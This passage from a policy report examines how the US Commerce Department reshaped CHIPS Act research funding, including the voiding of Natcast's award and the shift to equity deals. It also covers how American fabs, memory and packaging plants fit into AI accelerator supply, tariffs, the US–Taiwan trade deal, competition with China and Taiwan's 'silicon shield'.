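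A grant closes the gap between what a factory costs in the United States and what it costs abroad, but selling shares to the government at full value leaves that gap in place. If USA Rare Earth's stock was worth what Commerce credited it for, the company sold shares at a fair price. Such a sale helps a young company that can't easily raise money elsewhere, but it gives a profitable chipmaker little reason to choose Arizona over Taiwan.

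### What the research programs were meant to do

Commerce has changed the $11 billion research effort even more than the factory awards. Nearly all of the $7.8 billion in canceled research awards was for the National Semiconductor Technology Center.

The center addresses a problem that small chip companies and universities share. A new material or transistor may work in a laboratory, but proving that it can survive mass production requires equipment that few of them can afford. Commerce awarded $7.4 billion to a nonprofit called Natcast to run the center, in agreements signed between November 2023 and January 2025. Natcast registered 200 companies and academic institutions as members and planned three shared facilities:

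- NY Creates, a New York nonprofit, was to run a research facility for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the finest patterns on advanced chips. Natcast committed $825 million to it.
- A facility in Arizona was to build prototypes and test new materials and devices.
- A design center was to give members secure cloud services and a place to work on common problems.

Natcast also set up a workforce center to coordinate training across the industry.

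In January 2025, Commerce awarded $100 million each to Absolics, Applied Materials and Arizona State University for the packaging program. Absolics was working on substrates with glass cores, and Applied Materials on substrates with silicon cores. Substrates are the bases that carry and connect the chips in a package. Arizona State was developing a way to package chips while they are still in wafer form.

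A third program was to set up a Manufacturing USA institute for digital twins. A digital twin is a computer model of a machine or production line, updated with live data, that lets engineers test a change without interrupting production. The Semiconductor Research Corporation, an industry research nonprofit, won $285 million to run the institute and signed up more than 100 members. It estimated that digital twins could reduce development and manufacturing costs by more than 35%.

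NIST's own scientists do the research on measurement, or metrology. In one project they are developing 3D imaging of features below a chip's surface, and in another they are producing reference samples of very pure solids that companies can use to check their materials.

### The cancellations

In August 2025 Commerce told Natcast that its award was void. The Government Corporation Control Act bars a federal agency from creating a corporation to act as an agency unless a law specifically authorizes it. NIST had recruited a selection committee in 2023, the committee had picked a board, and the board had formed Natcast. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that Commerce had in effect established Natcast without authorization from the CHIPS Act. The office had earlier told Commerce that the arrangement was legal, but said it changed its view after finding errors in its previous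 reasoning.

Natcast laid off its staff and closed in September 2025. Commerce recovered most of the money it had paid, but $64.1 million had gone to costs such as leases.

The administration read the law much more strictly here than in the Intel case. A passive stake of 9.9% is probably not the same as creating a corporation to do an agency's work, so both legal positions can be right. Still, Commerce canceled a research center that Congress had ordered, because the act did not mention a corporation to run it. It defended the Intel stock purchase, though Paisner says the act does not mention that either.

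The other cancellations had no such legal basis. Commerce ended the digital-twin award in December 2025 because it did not match the administration's priorities, and the institute closed two months later. Commerce terminated one packaging award in April 2026. Another packaging recipient kept completing milestones for about ten months without being paid, then stopped work in February 2026. In mid-July Commerce was still deciding what to do with the two remaining packaging awards.

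NIST's internal research remains largely intact. Of its 65 measurement projects, one is finished and 64 are continuing. The projects had cost about $347 million by December 2025, most of the roughly $507 million that Commerce has spent from the $11 billion. NIST did close a forum where outside companies and researchers shared measurement data.

Commerce also let the Industrial Advisory Committee, which the law requires, lapse by not renewing its charter when it came due in November 2025. The panel of industry, university and laboratory experts had met five times between December 2022 and August 2024.

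### The new funding call

In September 2025 Commerce issued a broad agency announcement, an open call for companies to propose research in areas including AI, quantum technology and biotechnology. Commerce may require shares, warrants, patent licenses or royalties in return for its money. An April 2026 amendment also allows it to invest in a company without tying the money to a particular research project.

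By the end of July 2026, Commerce had announced these awards from the research money. xLight's award came through a separate solicitation. All of the awards include equity or are expected to.

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| xLight | $150 million | A light source for EUV machines that uses a particle accelerator | Final |
| SandboxAQ | $500 million | Using AI to develop new chipmaking materials | Final |
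| I-Pulse | $250 million | Silicon carbide chips for harsh environments | Final |
| Nine quantum computing awards | About $2 billion | Quantum computing | Preliminary |
| Seven awards announced July 29 | $874 million | The supply chain for computing hardware | Preliminary |

With the $389 million in letters of intent from October, the total is about $4.2 billion, more than a third of the research appropriation.

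Commerce says it made the change so that research spending would follow the current administration's priorities. The equity terms also give taxpayers a share if a funded company succeeds, which Natcast's members would not have had to give. xLight's project is close to the program's original purpose, since EUV machines are essential to making leading-edge chips. The quantum awards are harder to connect to that purpose, and GAO found that Commerce had not explained how any of the final awards or the quantum awards would serve the four programs Congress set up.

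Investing in companies also leaves a gap the center was designed to fill. A shared prototyping line helps many companies a little, so no single company has enough reason to build one, and Commerce can't easily earn a return on it through shares. The new funding call favors work that one company can own and profit from, which private investors are already more willing to fund.

Under a charter issued in April 2026, Commerce plans to run the National Semiconductor Technology Center itself. The law requires the center to be a consortium with private companies, the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation, and requires Commerce to set it up with the Defense Department. As of May, officials had not yet approached any of the three agencies about the center. GAO concluded that Commerce had lost at least two years of planning time and had no adequate plan for meeting the law's requirements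 on the center, the packaging program or the advisory committee. Commerce agreed to write those plans and said it would appoint a new committee. GAO gave Commerce until August 2027.

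## What the subsidized factories add to AI chip supply and the contest with China

American factories can already make the processor at the center of a leading AI accelerator. They can't yet supply its memory or join the two at scale, so a processor made in Arizona still has to be shipped to Asia before it can go into a data center.

### From wafer to finished accelerator

Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, a data-center GPU introduced in 2025, has two large processor dies and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in one package. Each stack has twelve layers of DRAM on top of a base die that controls them, so each package contains 96 DRAM dies.

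TSMC makes the processors. Its first Arizona fab has run a 4-nanometer process in volume since late 2024, with yields (the share of chips that work) comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment in Arizona*. Nvidia's Blackwell chips use a process from that family, and in October 2025 the two companies displayed the first Blackwell wafer made in Arizona. But the fab's largest customer is Apple, which expects more than 100 million chips from it in 2026, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, needs a 3-nanometer process that TSMC won't offer in Arizona until 2027.

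A rough calculation shows how much the later steps matter. A wafer has room for about 60 dies of Blackwell's size. Each GPU uses two, so if 40 work, the wafer supplies 20 GPUs. TSMC expects its Arizona site to produce tens of thousands of wafers a month for all its customers. If 10,000 of those were used for Blackwell, they would supply 200,000 GPUs a month. But those GPUs would need 1.6 million stacks of HBM, eight for each GPU, and no American plant yet makes HBM in volume.

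Three companies dominate HBM. SK hynix and Samsung make the DRAM for it in South Korea, and Micron does so in Japan and Taiwan. Micron's new Idaho fab will add American DRAM from 2027. SK hynix's Indiana plant will stack and package HBM from 2028, using DRAM from South Korea. Base dies also constrain HBM supply, because some come from the same fabs as processors. TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) lists base dies among the products competing for the company's scarce 3-nanometer capacity.

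The last step is advanced packaging. In TSMC's main method for AI chips, called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), the processor and HBM sit side by side on a thin layer with dense wiring between them. TSMC does this in Taiwan. *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (Qin and Yang, 2026) reported that the company is turning the small city of Taibao into one of the world's largest packaging bases. Intel has advanced packaging in New Mexico, but it uses different methods, and a customer can't simply move a finished design between the two.

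TSMC began building its first Arizona packaging plant in April 2026 and aims to start CoWoS packaging there before 2029, according to Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026). Amkor, an American packaging company, plans to start production nearby in early 2028. Until one of these plants is ready, a blockade of Taiwan would also delay accelerators whose processors were made in Phoenix.

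### The five projects

The table lists each company's direct funding, planned investment and schedule. The dates for Samsung, Micron, SK hynix and Amkor come from company plans published between 2024 and early 2026.

| Project | Direct funding | Planned investment | Product | Schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Arizona | $6.6 billion | $265 billion | Leading-edge logic, advanced packaging | First fab in production; second due in the third quarter of 2027 |
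| Samsung, Taylor, Texas | $4.7 billion | $37 billion | 2-nanometer logic | Start-up planned for 2026 |
| Micron, Idaho and New York | $6.2 billion | About $200 billion, including Virginia and research | DRAM, including HBM | First Idaho wafers in mid-2027; New York around 2030 |
| SK hynix, Indiana | $458 million | $3.9 billion | HBM packaging | 2028 |
| Amkor, Arizona | $407 million | $7 billion | Advanced packaging | Early 2028 |

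TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab on December 4, 2026, and dedicated a second campus. The two campuses cover 2,000 acres and will eventually run processes from 4 nanometers to A14, the generation after 2 nanometers. TSMC expects more than 18,000 employees on site, according to its announcement as reported in Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona fab, unveils South Campus* (2026). The announcement gave no production date for the new fab.

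At the ceremony, TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, spoke of an additional $100 billion investment in Arizona, and President Trump said the total was now $365 billion. TSMC then said Wei had meant the $100 billion announced in July and the total was still $265 billion. The White House stood by $365 billion, according to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026). The money is meant to pay for 12 fabs and packaging plants and a research center.

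The second fab is a better guide to how long these projects take. In December 2022 TSMC (2022) planned to start 3-nanometer production there in 2026. The date slipped to 2028, and in January 2026 the company moved it up to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner, as Focus Taiwan (2026) reported. In October it settled on the third quarter of 2027, according to *台积电法说会*, Zhang's (张) Chinese-language account of TSMC's earnings call. Even the accelerated schedule is later than the original one. The building was finished in 2025, but installing the equipment and getting it to produce usable chips takes about two more years.

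The later fabs are further from production. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that equipment would start moving into the third fab in September 2027 and that the fourth was in site preparation. TSMC expects 2-nanometer production in the third fab by the end of the decade.

### How much of this did the subsidies cause?

In *Statement from President Joe Biden on Final CHIPS Award for TSMC* (November 2024), Biden credited his administration with bringing about nearly $450 billion of private chip investment. The Trump administration credits its trade policy for TSMC's later expansion. TSMC itself mainly cites customer demand. The dates of TSMC's commitments help to assess these claims.

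| Date | Total commitment in Arizona | Federal support at the time |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | $12 billion | No subsidy law yet |
| December 2022 | $40 billion | CHIPS Act in force, no award to TSMC |
| April 2024 | $65 billion | Preliminary award of $6.6 billion |
| March 2025 | $165 billion | Same grant, now final, and a 25% tax credit |
| July 2026 | $265 billion | Same grant and a 35% tax credit |

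The case that the grant increased TSMC's investment is strongest for the third fab, which TSMC added in April 2024 as part of its preliminary agreement with Commerce. Expected subsidies probably helped with the first two fabs as well, since TSMC had made clear in 2020 that it was counting on federal support. But TSMC added the last $200 billion to its planned investment without getting a larger grant. The $6.6 billion grant was about 10% of the investment planned in 2024 and is 2.5% of the investment planned now.

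The grant is also small next to TSMC's other resources. The company's capital budget for 2026 is $60 billion to $64 billion, so the grant would cover less than six weeks of spending. TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) reports a gross margin of 67.7% and estimates that new overseas fabs will cut it by two to three percentage points at first and three to four later. Higher costs abroad were a serious obstacle when Congress wrote the act, but TSMC can absorb them at the prices AI customers now pay.

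That demand could fall. When an analyst asked Wei for a schedule for the $265 billion, he said it would "depend on the market situation."

Samsung's experience in Texas also suggests that customers matter more than grants. In April 2024, Samsung planned to invest more than $40 billion there, with up to $6.4 billion from Commerce. By December, with few customers for its most advanced processes, Samsung had cut its planned investment to $37 billion, and Commerce had cut the award to $4.7 billion. The project's prospects improved in July 2025, when Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract for AI chips.

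The Section 48D tax credit is harder to dismiss as an influence on TSMC's expansion. If $32 billion of a $40 billion fab qualifies, a 35% credit is worth $11.2 billion, far more than TSMC's entire grant. TSMC broke ground on its fifth fab 27 days before the credit's deadline for starting construction. The company attributed the expansion to demand for AI, high-performance computing and mobile chips, but the deadline also gave it a good reason to start before January.

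The early hiring that the National Bureau of Economic Research paper traced to the Senate vote of June 2021 began well before ChatGPT set off the AI boom, which is some evidence that subsidies mattered at first. The pandemic chip shortage was then at its height and might explain part of the hiring.

In *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024), the Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group projected that the United States would have 14% of world fabrication capacity in 2032, compared with 8% without the act. The association lobbied for the subsidies, and the comparison depends on guessing what companies would have built without them, but a gain of a few percentage points is plausible.

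As a jobs program, the act is expensive. TSMC expects 6,000 direct jobs at its first three Arizona fabs, or $1.1 million in grants per job before the tax credit. Including construction and supplier jobs lowers that figure, but the main reason to pay so much is to have the factories in the United States.

### Tariffs and the Taiwan deal

Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. In August 2025 Trump threatened a tariff of about 100% on chips, with an exemption for companies building in the United States. In January 2026 he proclaimed a much narrower tariff of 25% on certain advanced AI chips, such as Nvidia's H200.

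The tariff exempts chips for American data centers, research, startups and several other domestic uses, so it does not apply to most accelerators that add to US AI compute. It falls mainly on chips that pass through the country on their way to buyers abroad, and it gives the government a share of the sales to China that Trump had agreed to allow. American cloud companies therefore have little added reason to choose a processor made in Arizona over one made in Taiwan.

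The possibility of a broader tariff probably has more influence. The January proclamation raised that prospect and proposed tariff relief for companies that invest in American production. The United States and Taiwan announced a trade deal the next day that includes a version of this relief. A Taiwanese company building a US fab can import up to 2.5 times the fab's planned capacity without paying Section 232 duties. Once the fab is finished, the limit falls to 1.5 times its capacity. If a broad tariff takes effect, an Arizona fab will be valuable to TSMC partly because it lets the company import chips from Taiwan duty-free.

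Under the deal, Taiwanese companies are to invest $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan's government is to support another $250 billion for the wider supply chain. The two sides signed a fuller agreement in February 2026, the same month the Supreme Court struck down Trump's emergency tariffs. The ruling removed the legal basis for the general tariff rate Taiwan had negotiated down but did not affect Section 232. The US Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) presented TSMC's July expansion as a result of the deal. Wei, quoted in the same release, attributed it to American customers. Both explanations may be right, since a company that already expects to need more fabs can offer them in a trade negotiation.

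TSMC is now looking beyond Arizona. In October Wei said it was evaluating sites in Texas, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026). TSMC is also discussing using capacity at Terafab, Elon Musk's factory project, on the condition that TSMC runs the plant.

### Subsidies, export controls and China

Subsidies and export controls serve different purposes in the contest with China. Subsidies give the United States production it could rely on if Asian supply stopped, but they do not reduce China's supply of chips. Since October 2022, export controls have limited China's access to advanced AI chips and to the equipment for making them.

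In peacetime the new fabs may not add much to US AI compute. American companies can already buy chips from Taiwan, and a fab in Phoenix may replace one that TSMC would have built there. The subsidies add to the world's supply only if they lead companies to build more fabs in total, or to build them sooner. That could happen while TSMC is short of capacity and expanding in several countries, but the more certain benefit is insurance against losing Taiwan's chip supply. Export controls affect the balance of AI compute between the US and China sooner than the subsidies do, though they also give China a stronger reason to develop its own suppliers.

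China is spending heavily to do that, and US allies have programs of their own.

| Government | Main public commitments |
|---|---|
| United States | $39 billion in manufacturing incentives, plus a 35% tax credit |
| China | Three national investment funds totaling about 690 billion yuan (roughly $95 billion), plus local support |
| European Union | Plan for €43 billion in public and private investment by 2030 |
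| Japan | At least ¥10 trillion (roughly $65 billion) for chips and AI by fiscal 2030 |
| South Korea | 33 trillion won (roughly $23 billion) package from 2025, plus tax credits |

These sums aren't directly comparable. China's funds mostly buy stakes in companies, South Korea's package includes loans and infrastructure, and the European figure includes private money. The US total would be much larger with the tax credit included, because the credit has no fixed budget.

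More money also doesn't guarantee more leading-edge chips. China has subsidized its chipmakers for over a decade, but they can't buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that TSMC, Samsung and Intel use, so they rely on older equipment. The EU set out to make 20% of the world's chips by 2030. *The EU's strategy for microchips* (European Court of Auditors, 2025) found that the EU was very unlikely to meet this target and cited a forecast of 11.7%.

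China has had more success with mature-node chips, where older equipment is good enough and low prices win customers. Only about a tenth of the US direct funding went to current-generation and mature chips, so the program does little to reduce the risk that American carmakers and weapons manufacturers will come to depend on Chinese suppliers.

### Would domestic production make AI chips easier to oversee?

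Some researchers see control over chips as a practical way to regulate powerful AI, an approach called compute governance. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that chips are easier to govern than data or algorithms because large numbers of chips are hard to hide, governments can count them and deny them to particular users, and very few companies can make them.

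American fabs would strengthen the last of those advantages in some ways. US officials could inspect a plant in Arizona and demand its records without going through another government, which could help them establish how many accelerators it had made and for whom. Domestic production would also reduce the risk that someone tampers with a chip during manufacturing, which would matter if governments came to rely on security features inside the chip. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024) proposed such features to enforce export rules.

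But Washington already has a good deal of power over chips from Taiwan. Its rules cover many foreign-made chips produced with American technology, and American companies design most of the leading accelerators and can add security features to them wherever they are made.

In 2024, investigators found a TSMC-made die in an AI accelerator from Huawei, the Chinese company under US sanctions. TSMC had apparently made the part for another Chinese firm, Sophgo, which it then stopped supplying. Better checks on who was ordering the chips might have caught the problem earlier, whether the fab was in Taiwan or Arizona. Fab records are much less useful once a legitimate buyer has resold a chip or rented it out through a data center abroad. Someone would have to track the chip after the sale to find out where it went, and get access to the data center to find out what it is training.

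### Taiwan's silicon shield

The "silicon shield", a term the journalist Craig Addison popularized around 2000, is the idea that Taiwan's chip industry protects it from attack. China would hesitate to destroy factories that its own economy depends on, and the United States would have a strong reason to defend them. Critics of TSMC's expansion, including opposition politicians in Taiwan, worry that every fab in Arizona gives the United States less reason to defend Taiwan.

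Remarks by Commerce Secretary Lutnick added to those worries. In September 2025 he proposed that the United States make half of the chips it needs and Taiwan make the rest, and suggested that this would put the United States in a better position to protect Taiwan. In January 2026 he spoke of bringing 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, called that impossible.

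TSMC's current plans would leave most of its advanced production in Taiwan. Arizona is to have about 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2 nanometers and below once the company completes the fabs it announced before July 2026. The July expansion could raise that share, but TSMC is also building 13 leading-edge and packaging plants in Taiwan, compared with five or six abroad. It starts its newest processes in Taiwan because the first production lines need to be close to its researchers.

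Some people doubt that the shield was ever very strong. China claimed Taiwan long before TSMC existed, and Beijing might accept severe economic losses to take the island. The United States also has reasons to defend Taiwan that are unrelated to chips, such as the island's position in the western Pacific and its importance to Japan's security. On this view, some production in Arizona could even make American support more credible, because a president who could count on some chips during a war would be harder to intimidate with a blockade.

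That argument is more persuasive for the 2030s than for the next two years. The United States now has one TSMC fab in volume production and no CoWoS plant to package its AI chips. Even with packaging, the Arizona fabs would still depend on TSMC's researchers in Taiwan for each new process. If the island were cut off, the fabs might keep making their existing chips but would have trouble moving to the next generation.
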